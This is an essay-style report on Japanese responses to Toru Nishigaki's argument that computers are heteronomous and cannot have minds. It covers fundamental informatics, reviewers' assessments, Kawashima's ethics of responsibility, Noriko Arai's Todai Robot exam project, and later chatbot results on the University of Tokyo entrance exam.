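# How Japanese researchers and critics have received Toru Nishigaki's scepticism about AI

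## What Nishigaki argued about machines, minds and the singularity

Toru Nishigaki (born 1948) is a Japanese computer engineer turned information scholar who holds that computers differ in kind from living things and cannot have minds. He mainly criticises the singularity hypothesis, the prediction that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence, often dated to about 2045. The American engineer Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. Nishigaki regards the hypothesis as a myth with religious roots. He bases this view on a theory of life and information that he began developing in the early 2000s, some years before deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) brought AI back into the news.

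Nishigaki came to AI from industry. After graduating in mathematical engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1972, he joined the electronics firm Hitachi, where he worked on a mathematical model of a mainframe's operating system. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) interview with him and two other researchers, he recalled that at Stanford in 1980 he found engineers working on expert systems, programs meant to stand in for lawyers and doctors, while other scholars studied how such technology affected society. Back in Japan he worked on the fifth-generation computer, a heavily funded national AI project, until overwork damaged his health and he left for a university post. The AI boom collapsed soon afterwards, and Nishigaki thinks it failed in Japan mainly because engineers ignored the ideas behind AI. In 2000 he became a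 founding member of a University of Tokyo graduate school that aimed to combine the liberal arts with computer engineering.

Three of Nishigaki's books matter most here. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2016, the year Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. Around that time, *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* ("Discern AI's true potential"), an interview series run by his former employer Hitachi, introduced him as a cool observer of the frenzy. *AI Genron* (2018), roughly "Principles of AI", is subtitled "God's rule and human freedom" and contains his full philosophical case. *AI人類学* (*AI Jinruigaku*, "AI anthropology") appeared in May 2026, when conversational AI was already in everyday use.

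### Information as meaning for a living thing

All three books rest on what Nishigaki calls fundamental informatics (*kiso jōhōgaku*). In the mid-twentieth century, the communications engineer Claude Shannon built a theory of information by leaving out meaning and asking only how efficiently a channel carries symbols. In *The Range of Fundamental Informatics*, Nishigaki instead defines information as whatever has significance for an organism, which includes value for survival as well as the dictionary sense of a word.

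Nishigaki separates three layers of information. When someone listens to a piece of music, the sound changes something in that listener's own stock of memories and meanings. This inner change is life information, and it differs from one listener to the next. When the listener puts the impression into words that other people can read, the words are social information. When an email program carries those words as a string of symbols, by rules that have nothing to do with what they mean, they are also mechanical information. All mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information, so Nishigaki considers it a plain misunderstanding to think that data on the internet hold no living meaning for people. He argues only that the rules by which a computer handles the symbols do not depend on that meaning.

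The theory belongs to a family of theories that he calls neocybernetics, a name he borrows from the literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media scholar Mark Hansen. Classical cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, put the observer outside the system under study. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster's second-order cybernetics included the observer in the model. At about the same time the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production, meaning that an organism continually makes its own components and so its own way of working. Writers in this tradition call machines "allopoietic" because they make, and are made by, something other than themselves. Ernst von Glasersfeld's radical constructivism, a school of psychology, added the idea that a mind builds its picture of the world instead of receiving a copy.

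Nishigaki takes from all of them the idea of a closed system. An organism perceives in its own way, acts on what it perceives, and revises its picture accordingly, but it never steps outside that picture to compare it with the world. He denies that this leaves each of us alone in a private universe. He says a shared reality gradually forms when many living observers observe one another.

### The argument in five steps

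With these terms in place, the case against machine minds runs as follows.

1. A living thing sets its own operating rules and changes them as it adapts to its surroundings.
2. The way in which it changes them arises inside it too, and nobody outside can fully observe or predict it. This is closure.
3. A computer is a heteronomous system: people fix its operating rules from outside, so an observer could in principle work out its output from its input.
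4. Free will and responsibility require the kind of autonomy that steps 1 and 2 describe, and so does a mind. A computer has none of the three.
5. Computers will therefore not surpass human intelligence, and the singularity will not come.

Nishigaki's definition of autonomy requires more than self-adjustment, which many programs can already do. *&lt;Book Review&gt; Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Katsuya Yamamoto's chapter-by-chapter account of the 2018 book, describes a definition with several tiers. An organism has rules of behaviour and a meta-rule for changing them. The meta-rule also changes, in a way that no outside observer can grasp. A learning program changes its behaviour too, but it does so by a procedure that somebody wrote.

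The third step depends on the words "in principle". *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* covers mind, heart and soul) summarises Nishigaki's position in English. He wrote it for a lecture at a symposium on 14 October 2019, which about 260 people attended (Kyoto University, 2019). In it, he grants that some AI programs are complex and opaque enough to be "pseudo-autonomous", meaning that they look self-governing and their makers may fail to predict them. He still classes them as heteronomous because they act only as people have directed or programmed them. The distinction thus concerns where a system's rules come from, so unpredictable behaviour does not undermine it. A later part of this report covers whether anything else could.

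Nishigaki's theory complicates his distinction between autonomous and heteronomous systems, because whether a system counts as autonomous depends partly on the observer's position. His paper on fundamental informatics gives the example of employees at a meeting. They can think whatever they like, but the firm takes up only remarks that fit the agenda, and anyone who keeps straying from it will eventually be shut out. The employees therefore look like rule-bound components from the firm's perspective, even though each is autonomous when seen from within. Nishigaki does not extend this reasoning to computers, all of which he calls heteronomous.

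To illustrate the fourth step, Nishigaki usually asks who is responsible when a medical diagnosis program makes an error. Under compatibilism, a common philosophical view, people are responsible when they could have chosen otherwise. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki thinks a program that follows its algorithm has no such freedom, so the blame must go to a person.

The fifth step is the least secure, because it needs the extra premise that intelligence itself depends on being alive. One could accept that a computer has no mind and still expect it to outdo people at every task. Hiroshi Yoshioka, a professor at Kyoto University, took this position in an essay printed just after a short preface by Nishigaki (2019), in *人間が神になる未来を阻止しよう* ("Let us stop a future in which humans become gods"). Yoshioka, who did not mention Nishigaki, wrote that machines will beat us at everything we can do, since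 anyone who defines human beings by their abilities has already described them as a kind of AI.

In *AI Genron*, Nishigaki offers an argument to fill this gap. He draws on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who distinguishes two kinds of possibility. A throw of dice picks one outcome from a list that is complete beforehand. Occasionally, though, something comes about that was on no list, and Nishigaki's example is the origin of life. A statistical program works in the first way, drawing answers from a model of past data. An organism has to get through situations that nobody has met before, in time that does not repeat, and Nishigaki thinks it can produce something really new in doing so. This argument supports step 5 independently, but it needs the strong premise that no recombination of past data ever amounts to novelty of the second kind.

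### The cat and the yellowtail

Nishigaki's most concrete example was the best-known success of early deep learning, a network built by Google researchers that learned to pick out cats in images. Enthusiasts concluded that AI had begun to acquire, by itself, concepts that work in human society. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki replied that the network had sorted patterns in a way that happened to match the way humans sort them.

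Nishigaki illustrates the difference with an example from the supermarket. Japanese shops sell yellowtail under two names, *hamachi* if it was farmed and *buri* if it was caught wild. The distinction depends on how the fish lived, and therefore what a buyer expects of it, rather than on its shape. A system that groups pictures by likeness has no basis for separating them. It might get the labels right by picking up some visible trace of farming, but it would not have learned what the distinction is for. For Nishigaki, a concept belongs to creatures with a stake in the matter, here people who buy and eat fish. Taken strictly, the example counts against learning concepts from appearance alone, which the cat experiment was supposed to have achieved.

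Nishigaki thinks enthusiasm for AI rests on the assumption that an objective world exists just as we perceive it and that engineers can copy it into a machine. He calls this naive realism, and argues that philosophers since Kant have discredited it but AI researchers have ignored their criticism. He sees the claim that the brain produces the mind as an example, because it describes only how the mind looks to someone examining a brain from outside.

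Nishigaki then accuses the singularity theorists of contradicting themselves. He says "artificial intelligence" can mean either an imitation of human knowing or the attainment of universal, absolute truth. Kurzweil and like-minded theorists want the second but pursue it through the first, by proposing to reverse-engineer the brain or upload minds into computers. The human brain is imperfect, so a faithful copy would be imperfect too, and nothing in the copying leads to absolute knowledge. This objection applies to anyone who expects a copied brain to deliver final truth. It is weaker against a forecaster who wants only a copy that runs faster than the original and can then be enlarged, because that machine would have to be better than us but not infallible.

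Nishigaki also considers a route that doesn't involve brains, in which many specialised AI systems linked through the cloud together amount to a general intelligence. He concedes that such a network may come closer to a thinking machine than anything else, but he still considers it heteronomous because humans write the description of how it works.

### Monotheism, power and the intelligence amplifier

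Nishigaki argues that intelligent people believe in the singularity because they have inherited a story. In *AI Genron* he traces it to three ideas in Judaism and Christianity: a God who created the universe to a plan, a plan written in *logos* so that correct reasoning can recover it, and a chosen few with the authority to interpret it. He says the doctrine of the Trinity, which the Council of Nicaea adopted in 325, brought God and man close together, and he blames it for AI's shifts between the aims of copying humans and transcending them. Calvinists later read worldly success as a sign of salvation, and he sees rich technologists as the new elect. In the 2019 preface he calls Kurzweil, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari transhumanists, people who hope to pass beyond the human condition. He writes that they mistake data processing for wisdom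 because people stretched Shannon's theory beyond its proper use. He adds that orthodox believers would call the wish to become God a heresy.

This is a sweeping historical claim. Nishigaki also points to the Jewish ancestry of Kurzweil, Google's founders and other computer scientists, but this is poor evidence, because people's ancestry does not show where their beliefs came from. Even a correct account of the forecast's origins would explain only why it appeals to people. To show that the forecast is false, Nishigaki has to rely on the five steps.

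The religious thesis is more useful as a warning about power. Someone can secretly steer an AI system while presenting it to the public as an independent subject and its output as an oracle. Operators can then disown the harm. An investor can blame the program for a ruinous tip, and a firm that scores people by schooling and medical history can present discrimination as calculation. When human and machine judgements are mixed, nobody can tell which was wrong. In the interview with JST, Nishigaki feared that the technology, "if left alone", might run completely out of control. That fits his denial that machines have wills, because he was worried about the direction people were giving AI. He remarked that hard-pressed developers have little time to think about the effects of their products.

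Nishigaki ends *AI Genron* by recommending the intelligence amplifier (IA), a computer that strengthens human thinking, as a better goal than an independent artificial mind. He described to JST an ambitious version of this idea, which he had proposed in a 2014 book. It would connect AI's decisions with public philosophy and set standards for justice and safety, through a dialogue that weighs the good of the whole community against the basic rights of each member.

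### What changed after generative AI

*AI Jinruigaku* appeared eight years after *AI Genron*, and ChatGPT was released in between. It keeps much of the earlier book's order of topics. The second chapter of the 2018 book went from brain-like computing to the singularity hypothesis. The new book opens with a chapter on the arrival of the brain-like computer, which moves from big data and deep learning to large language models and also ends with the singularity hypothesis. The next chapter discusses the causes of Japan's "digital defeat", a theme that goes back to Nishigaki's years on the fifth-generation project.

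The emphasis has moved, and the subtitle now refers to "super-ethics in the age of generative AI" instead of God's rule and human freedom. Kodansha's presentation of the book, *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* ("Will generative AI bring us happiness?"), treats the spread of chatbots as irreversible and promises a "third way" that neither simply affirms AI nor simply rejects it. The phrase is the publisher's, and the position is less new than it sounds, because the intelligence amplifier was already a way of using computers without believing in artificial minds. In 2018 Nishigaki asked whether machines could become what their promoters promised, whereas in 2026 people use them everywhere and the question is whether that will do humanity any good.

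The chapter headings and Kodansha's description don't suggest that Nishigaki has given up the claim that machines are heteronomous. The yellowtail example is harder to use against language models, since they learn from what people write about fish and not only from how fish look. But in fundamental informatics that text is still mechanical information, and whatever it means about *hamachi* and *buri* comes from the living people who wrote it and who read it.

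## Reviewers and scholars who accepted the argument and built on it

The Japanese scholars who took up Nishigaki's argument most sympathetically came from philosophy and information studies. They generally accepted that machines differ in kind from living things, and spent much more effort on working out what follows from this, above all for responsibility, than on testing whether it is true.

### What the reviewers endorsed

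Katsuya Yamamoto's 14-page review of the 2018 book, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI genron* (2019), appeared in Yamaguchi University's philosophy journal. It is mostly summary, with about three pages of assessment near the end. Yamamoto likes that the book stays calm during a boom, and he agrees that the observer's standpoint matters to how a living thing knows the world. He complains that people use "autonomous system" loosely, and he finds Nishigaki's stricter definition, with its changing meta-rule, very convincing. From this he concludes, in a single sentence, that every AI is heteronomous because people programmed it.

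Yamamoto treats "programmed" and "heteronomous" as if they meant the same thing, but that step needs more support. In deep learning, people write a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numerical values that govern how the program behaves. Nishigaki can reply that the training procedure is the meta-rule and that people fixed it in advance. But someone has to make and defend that reply, because the definition depends on whether an outsider could in principle follow how a system's rules change, and the fact that somebody wrote the program doesn't settle that.

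Yamamoto is more original on the social consequences. Nishigaki had warned that operators might hide discrimination behind a machine's verdict. Yamamoto adds that discrimination can occur without such intent. Existing social prejudices can enter a system when people program it or when it learns from large datasets, and the system then strengthens and entrenches them. He has in mind programs that score people's credit or estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The public may also come to treat such verdicts as oracles without anyone encouraging them to.

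Yamamoto's other addition comes from economics. In *The Affluent Society*, J. K. Galbraith argued that advertising creates consumers' wants, which he called the "dependence effect". Yamamoto thinks that automatic recommendations based on browsing history take this further. If people mostly buy what a system has steered them towards, economists can no longer assume that purchases reveal a free person's rational choice. This point fits awkwardly with the theory he has just praised. A shopper is a closed, autonomous system by Nishigaki's definition, however many advertisements she sees, yet Yamamoto fears that she is gradually losing her autonomy. He must be using the word in its everyday sense, the ability to make up one's own mind, which a person can lose while remaining autonomous in Nishigaki's sense.

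Yamamoto agrees entirely with Nishigaki's closing recommendation, the intelligence amplifier, meaning computers that strengthen human thinking, and calls for research on how to introduce it. The recommendation is the easiest part of the book to accept, because it doesn't depend on whether a computer could ever have a mind.

Other reviews are less informative. Masaru Yoneyama's two-page review, *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics* (2019), appeared in *Socio-Informatics*, the journal of the Society of Socio-Informatics. It covers a volume whose subtitle is a question about whether artificial intelligence can live in its own world. The review shows that the field was following Nishigaki's work, but not that it agreed with him. No newspaper review of *AI Genron* has come to light. On 23 June 2026 Kodansha ran a piece on *AI Jinruigaku* in its daily recommendations column,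 under a headline that called Nishigaki a leading authority. Kodansha labelled the piece a review, but it is advertising for a book Kodansha publishes.

### Ishida and the study of "Homo Machinalius"

Kaori Ishida (2018), in *The Dissolution of the Self*, praises Nishigaki more warmly than Yamamoto does but draws a weaker conclusion. Ishida is a philosopher at Komazawa Women's University who works in phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. She writes about "Homo Machinalius", her name for a future humanity that has merged with machines. An earlier paper of hers relied on the singularity hypothesis to discuss how such beings would understand themselves and what make-up would mean to them. She regretted that she had seemed to accept the hypothesis without question, so she opened this sequel with a list of its faults. She mainly followed Nishigaki because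 she found his reasoning more precise and persuasive than that of the other critics.

Ishida takes five obstacles from Nishigaki, including his objections to seeking absolute knowledge by copying an imperfect brain, to naive realism and to the monotheist ideal of omniscience. She notes that an AI aiming at practical knowledge instead would have to cope with words whose meanings are vague and sometimes conflict. She also argues that a computer cannot connect the symbols it handles with what they mean, which is known in philosophy as the symbol grounding problem. Finally, a heteronomous machine works within a framework that somebody set beforehand, so it will always meet problems that fall outside it. Ishida identifies this with the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine could know what is relevant to a situation.

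Ishida adds a sixth obstacle. Computers are based on formal logic, and logicians have never built a language that can express everything people can say. Until they do, she argues, the singularity is impossible in principle. This requirement is too strict, because a machine could surpass people at reasoning without being able to express everything, just as one person can surpass another.

Ishida defines an autonomous system as one that can deal by itself with whatever problems arise, whereas Nishigaki defines it as one whose rules come from within. A machine that coped well with unfamiliar problems would therefore count against Ishida's claim, but Nishigaki could call it pseudo-autonomous and keep his. Ishida borrows that defence when she says that deep learning only raises the probability of a right answer and merely looks like independent thought, but her definition still ties her argument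 to how well machines perform.

The two admirers also disagree about the most difficult chapter of *AI Genron*, which deals with Meillassoux. Meillassoux's speculative realism is an attempt to break with "correlationism", the view, dominant since Kant, that we can speak of the world only as it relates to us. According to Yamamoto's chapter summary, Nishigaki examined speculative realism as a foundation for AI, found it insufficient, and sided with the correlationists. Ishida writes that Nishigaki uses "speculative realism" to mean the view that natural laws look as they do because humans see them that way, which is close to what Meillassoux was attacking. Yamamoto's English abstract states that Nishigaki proposes speculative realism as the alternative to naive realism. This contradicts Yamamoto's own Japanese summary. The confusion matters because Nishigaki used Meillassoux to argue that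 only living things produce something really new. Neither Ishida nor Yamamoto assesses that argument, though it is the main support for the claim that machines will never overtake us.

Ishida keeps the concept of Homo Machinalius despite her six objections, because they apply only to an extension of present science and technology. Such beings might still appear through a breakthrough or by some other route, and she thinks philosophy should consider any situation that people can imagine. It is enough for her that present-day research is heading towards this goal, whether or not it succeeds.

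She then reasons that beings who could exchange their bodies and rewrite their memories would have no single self that lasted from birth to death, and that the ideas of responsibility and free will would lose their influence. Ishida finds this less alarming than it sounds, arguing that the modern self is itself recent and reached Japan only after the country opened to the West in the nineteenth century. When Nishigaki asks who is to blame for a machine's error, he assumes that some human being is responsible. Ishida imagines a future in which that assumption fails too, even though no machine has acquired a mind.

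### Kawashima's ethics of responsibility

Shigeo Kawashima has done the most to turn Nishigaki's distinction into an ethics. The refereed paper *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence* (Kawashima 2016) starts from autopoiesis. Kawashima argues that the AI systems of the 2010s boom are allopoietic, because they do not produce themselves and must produce outputs that serve purposes people have set. An allopoietic machine does not meet the conditions for responsibility, so blaming it makes little sense, and the ethics of AI is therefore simply ethics for human beings.

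Kawashima sees a complication in how readily people treat things as persons and grow fond of things that resemble living creatures. If a great many people grew very fond of AI, society would have to respond. Even then, he argues, we should remember that an AI is neither a natural person nor a juridical person, such as a company.

The comparison with companies raises a difficulty, because the law holds a company responsible even though it isn't an organism. Neocybernetics offers an answer. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated social systems as autopoietic too, made of communications that continually produce further communications. On that view, a company could count as autopoietic, though a computer would not. But the distinction depends on extending a biological idea to society, and a reader might reject that step while accepting everything Maturana and Varela wrote about cells.

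*Collective responsibility under AI network* (Kawashima, 2019) takes up a harder case, in which several AI systems work together and nobody can trace a harm to a particular person or firm. To deal with such cases, some European politicians backed a proposal before the European Parliament to recognise "electronic persons". Kawashima rejects it because it would give the standing of a person to something that is not autopoietic. He recommends collective responsibility instead, so that victims would receive compensation even when no culprit could be found, and people would not turn against developing or using AI.

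Where a particular person or organisation is clearly at fault, Kawashima wants that party, and not just the group, to answer for it. He argues that otherwise developers and users would grow careless, deliberate offenders would escape responsibility, and nobody would have much reason to improve the technology. These are good reasons, but they depend little on autopoiesis, since a lawyer who thought that machines might one day have minds could support the same arrangement today. The theory matters mainly in the argument against electronic persons, where it gives a reason to refuse machines legal standing however capable they are.

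Kawashima and Nishigaki also wrote a book together, *AI Rinri* ("AI ethics", 2019). Kawashima explains his view of the distinction most fully in his own book, *Mirai Gijutsu no Rinri* ("The ethics of future technology"), which includes a table comparing people with machines. He gives both full marks for logical inference, keeping a steady internal state, copying themselves, learning and the working of neurons. A refrigerator holds its temperature as a body does, and a spam filter learns from examples that somebody has labelled. He gives both a half mark for autonomy, because the word means different things in the two cases. Autopoiesis is the only criterion on which people score and machines don't.

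Kawashima grants machines nearly everything that earlier defenders of human uniqueness tried to reserve for people, and he rests the difference on one property. In the argument with Kurzweil, he accepts that if brains and processors do the same kind of work, and processors keep getting faster, computers will eventually pull ahead. But he disputes the premise that the work is the same. He expects similar forecasts to keep returning, even after the present ones go out of fashion, for as long as people see human and machine information processing as continuous.

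Kawashima differs from Nishigaki on religion. He agrees that Jewish and Christian ideas about creation influence Western attitudes to artificial life, and he mentions the golem, a clay figure brought to life by letters. But he also finds the wish for artificial life in Japan, where the boundary between living and non-living things is looser and audiences loved the robot boy Astro Boy. He thinks both traditions have sustained work on AI and robots, though the main technical directions came from the West. If so, monotheism may explain the form of the singularity story, but it can't be the only source of the desire behind it.

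Kawashima is also gentler with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Nishigaki has called a transhumanist. He objects that Floridi extends moral worth to anything describable as information, and so puts organisms and computers in one class, but he notes that Floridi denies that computers can handle meaningful information. When a Japanese translation of Floridi's short introduction to information appeared, Kawashima's commentary presented Floridi's theory alongside neocybernetics as one of several approaches.

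### When programs act together

Nishigaki classes even a network of AI systems as heteronomous. In a later chapter of *Mirai Gijutsu no Rinri*, Kawashima agrees that each program is heteronomous but argues that autonomy can appear at the level of the social system once many programs interact within a society.

Kawashima's best example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs, each designed to protect the funds it managed, sold shares in response to one another, and the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9% within minutes. People had written every program, but nobody could step in fast enough. He also observes that no one can survey all of the world's networked computing, and that not even the largest technology firm could halt its development alone.

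He keeps this consistent with Nishigaki's theory by attributing the autonomy to the market, not the machines. A social system consists of communications, and people and machines alike serve it only as suppliers of material. A convenience store can replace a cashier with another person or a machine, as long as customers can still pay. The cashier's private thoughts make no difference unless they enter the communication.

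If Kawashima is right, events can escape human control without any machine becoming autonomous, let alone conscious. Denying that computers have minds then gives no reassurance about loss of control, which is much of what people fear when they talk about the singularity. Kawashima's own, more immediate worry is that AI working inside social systems can give them a "distorted autonomy" that shuts some people out.

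Kawashima argued in *Distinction and Intersection of Mental Dimension / Social Dimension*, a 2017 paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, that ethics looks different from the mental and social standpoints. Kawashima held that AI had already entered society's communications but not the human mind, which still operated as an autopoietic system.

### The theory in information studies

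Nishigaki's theory of information, fundamental informatics, had followers before he wrote his books on AI. He developed it partly because, as he recalled, able graduate students gave confused answers when he asked them what information is or how to measure it. He blamed a university system that rewarded quick applications and neglected basic concepts. He wanted a theory that could explain, for example, how a reader can finish a thick book and say that it contained little information.

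Two papers in the journal *tripleC*, both from the University of Tokyo graduate school that Nishigaki had helped to found, extended his theory in English. Wataru Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, explains that Japanese scholars had read autopoiesis in two ways. Hideo Kawamoto, the philosopher who translated Maturana and Varela's book, held that an autopoietic system draws its own boundary by operating, so an observer is irrelevant to its existence. Maturana kept the observer in the theory and tried to explain observation as something living things do. Hashimoto sides with Maturana and counts Nishigaki on the same side.

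On Kawamoto's reading, whether something is autopoietic is a fact about the thing itself. Nishigaki kept the observer central, so in the later argument about AI he also had to show that a computer is heteronomous from every point of view.

Yohei Nishida (2011), in *The Relationship between Autopoiesis Theory and Biosemiotics*, found a tension in another part of the theory. Nishigaki's definition of information needs the organism to be closed and also to find meaning in its surroundings. He had borrowed from both systems theory and biosemiotics, the study of how living things use signs, which the Danish scholar Søren Brier had tried to merge, but he stayed closer to systems theory. Nishida explains that Maturana and Varela wanted to describe life without using the idea of information. They held that a closed system cannot tell a disturbance from outside from one that arises within it, but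 a creature that reads signs must be able to tell them apart.

Nishigaki's solution is the "hierarchical autonomous communication system". Strictly speaking, closed systems cannot pass information to one another. But an observer can arrange them in levels, as when a firm constrains what its employees say in a meeting, and then describe communication as if something had been transmitted. Nishigaki calls this transmission a useful fiction. Nishida regards the conflict as a real difficulty for any unified theory of information. He recommends starting from how observers come to know things and leaving aside what information ultimately is.

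Interest in this family of theories lasted into the AI boom, and in 2019 *Socio-Informatics* ran a feature on neocybernetics that included Kawashima's paper on collective responsibility. But the group of scholars involved was fairly small. Kawashima's two papers and Yoneyama's review all appeared in that journal, and both English papers came from Nishigaki's graduate school.

### Little trace in the guidelines

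Nishigaki's theory reached people who were discussing Japan's official AI guidelines, but there is no clear evidence that it shaped the guidelines. In November 2017 the philosopher Minao Kukita submitted a survey, *人工知能の倫理* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), to a council that the communications ministry had set up in 2016, partly to draft guidelines for AI development. One paragraph accurately summarises Nishigaki's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, including the argument from autopoiesis. The book is one title in the survey's long reading list, which also covers Bostrom and Floridi, and Kukita does not connect it with the guidelines.

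According to Kukita, the Cabinet Office convened a twelve-member panel on AI and society in 2016. Nishigaki was not on that panel either. Its members included the mathematician Noriko Arai and the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo.

In March 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, to which Kawashima presented his paper that year, published ethical guidelines that partly conflict with his view. Most of the nine articles concern researchers' conduct, such as fairness, safety and respect for privacy, but the last is a demand that artificial intelligence itself comply with ethics. Kawashima had argued a year earlier that AI ethics comes down to ethics for people, and by that argument the demand should be directed at people.

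## How Noriko Arai and Yutaka Matsuo reached their views by other routes

Noriko Arai and Yutaka Matsuo, who both sat on the Cabinet Office's 2016 panel, started from computers instead of living things. Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), led a project to build a program that could pass Japan's hardest university entrance exam. She concluded, largely from the program's mistakes, that machines do not understand meaning, a view close to Nishigaki's. Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, concluded from the success of deep learning that it offers a way to overcome one of AI's oldest obstacles.

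### Arai's argument from mathematics

Arai (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks*, described AI's limits and warned that many Japanese people read badly. The book came out in the same year as *AI Genron* and sold more than 300,000 copies in Japan. She argues that machines cannot understand because computers only calculate, and the mathematics they use (logic, probability and statistics) does not capture meaning.

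Arai, who specialises in the foundations of mathematics, explained the first half of this argument historically in a lecture that Fujitsu printed. Mathematicians used to write partly in ordinary language. After Russell's paradox exposed a contradiction in their work, they thought of writing mathematics so that a machine could follow it. That idea led to Alan Turing's imaginary computing machine and then to real computers. Arai concludes that every AI system is written entirely in mathematics.

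Her slides for a talk on reading, *ＡＩ時代を生きるための『読解力』とは* ("What is 'reading ability' for living in the age of AI?"), illustrate the second half with the example of someone asking a phone for a good Chinese restaurant nearby. The program picks out keywords, replaces "nearby" with a place name from the phone's location, searches for pages containing those words and ranks them. It can give an excellent answer without knowing what a restaurant is. Arai adds that such a system cannot guarantee that its answer is right, although with enough data and deep learning it often will be.

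It is hard to deny that AI runs on mathematics, so the argument depends on the claim that mathematics cannot capture meaning. In *The impact of A.I. on education*, Arai and Matsuzaki (2014) make a more modest claim, that no theory had yet bridged the gap between ordinary language, with its context, and a formal language that a computer can process. Such a theory might still come, or a program might bridge the gap without one. Arai usually speaks of "present and near-future" AI, which leaves room for either possibility, but her argument from the nature of mathematics, if it worked, would rule out machine understanding permanently.

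### The Todai Robot

Arai and Matsuzaki wrote that debates about whether symbols can have meaning were interesting but did not show which skills would still give people an advantage over machines in the labour market. Arai told her Fujitsu audience that from about 2006 she had been sure machine learning would spread through society, and that she wanted a proof that would convince the public. In 2011 NII started the Todai Robot Project, named after the Japanese abbreviation for the University of Tokyo. Its targets were a high score on the national multiple-choice test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021. In *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?*, the sub-project director Yusuke Miyao discussed these targets with Tainaka (2013).

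The "robot" was a collection of programs. Teams from universities and companies chose subjects that suited their research, and the best result in each subject counted as the robot's mark. Arai and Matsuzaki found that simple factual questions, which search-based systems answered very well, made up less than a tenth of the national test. In social studies, more than three-quarters of the questions asked whether a statement was true. To answer one, a program had to infer from Yasunari Kawabata winning the Nobel Prize for his novel *Snow Country* that he wrote it, but not draw the same conclusion if he had only criticised it. Matching words does not distinguish the two cases. In the project's evaluations, the best system scored 57%.

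Mathematics suited the machine better because mathematicians already have a formal language for it. One program analysed the Japanese text of a problem and then did the hard part, translating it into set theory. A second step rewrote the result in a narrower language, for which a known procedure can work out the answer.

The system's scores rose quickly at first. Japanese schools report marks on a scale where the average candidate gets 50 and ten points equal one standard deviation. The system scored 45.0 in a 2013 mock of the national test, with 387 marks out of 900. According to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) ("Above 50 in six subjects of a mock national test"), it reached 57.8 in 2015 and 57.1 in 2016. The 2016 result gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to some department at 535 of Japan's 756 universities. It did better still on a mock of the University of Tokyo's written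 mathematics paper for science applicants, scoring 76.2 and solving four of the six problems without human help.

People did help elsewhere, by rewriting every physics question in a form the program could process and correcting some of its readings in the multiple-choice mathematics papers. Without those corrections, the program would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper instead of 70 and 59. It got 14 marks out of 50 for English listening and 3 out of 20 for a long world history essay, though the human candidates averaged only 4.6 on that essay.

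The robot never passed the University of Tokyo's exam. According to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), an overview of a similar American project, the attempt reportedly ended in 2016, partly because it was so hard to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Work on parts of the problem continued, and Univ Journal later reported that the English system had struggled to find the sentence that did not belong in a passage, but that a new technique raised its score on the same test from 154 to 185. Finding that sentence seems to require understanding what the passage is about, so the improvement was an early sign that better statistics could overcome weaknesses of the kind Arai had attributed to a failure to grasp meaning.

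### Children who read like machines

Arai drew a second lesson from the project, one that Nishigaki's theory would not have suggested. In slides for the Cabinet Office, she asked why pupils who ought to understand meaning were losing to an AI that did not. To see whether pupils could read their textbooks, she and her colleagues gave about 1,200 of them short passages from textbooks in subjects other than Japanese and English. She cautioned that the sample was too small to settle the question and planned to test 15,000 more.

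By July 2017 Arai was more confident. Arai and Ozaki (2017), in *デジタライゼーション時代に求められる人材育成* ("Developing the people that the age of digitalisation needs"), reported that a considerable number of people read only superficially, much as AI does. They argued that people would keep a role as long as some jobs required understanding context and judging situations, but only if people could do those things. They suggested shifting Japanese lessons towards logical reading. In a piece for the education company Benesse, Arai blamed children's shrinking vocabulary partly on homes with no newspapers, no shared television dramas and walls kept bare for style, and advised schools to put up posters in the toilets.

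Arai also worried about what convenient machines do to their users. In a 2016 essay for Hitachi's journal, 日立評論, she explained why she owns no microwave oven. People who heat a rice cake in one know at first that it tastes better grilled. They accept the worse version to save trouble, confident that they can go back to the grill whenever it matters. Following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, Arai thought they were mistaken because tools gradually change the people who use them. Her example involves no deception, whereas Nishigaki feared that operators would use a machine's authority to deceive the public.

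### The machines that passed

LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that builds AI systems for businesses, began testing general-purpose chatbots on the same exams in 2023. The company profits from enthusiasm about AI, and in its slides it announced an age in which anyone can cheaply hire a University of Tokyo-level brain (LifePrompt, 2025). But the scores are more credible than that claim because teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the written answers.

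ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2024. In 2025 two models scored high enough for Science III, the medical track and the hardest to enter. Matsuo (2025), in *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Trends in AI and the growth of its ecosystem"), gave the marks as 374 out of 550 for OpenAI's o1 and 369 for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 passed by less than one mark. In the university's table of marks for 2025, the lowest successful candidate scored 368.67 and the highest 473.06.

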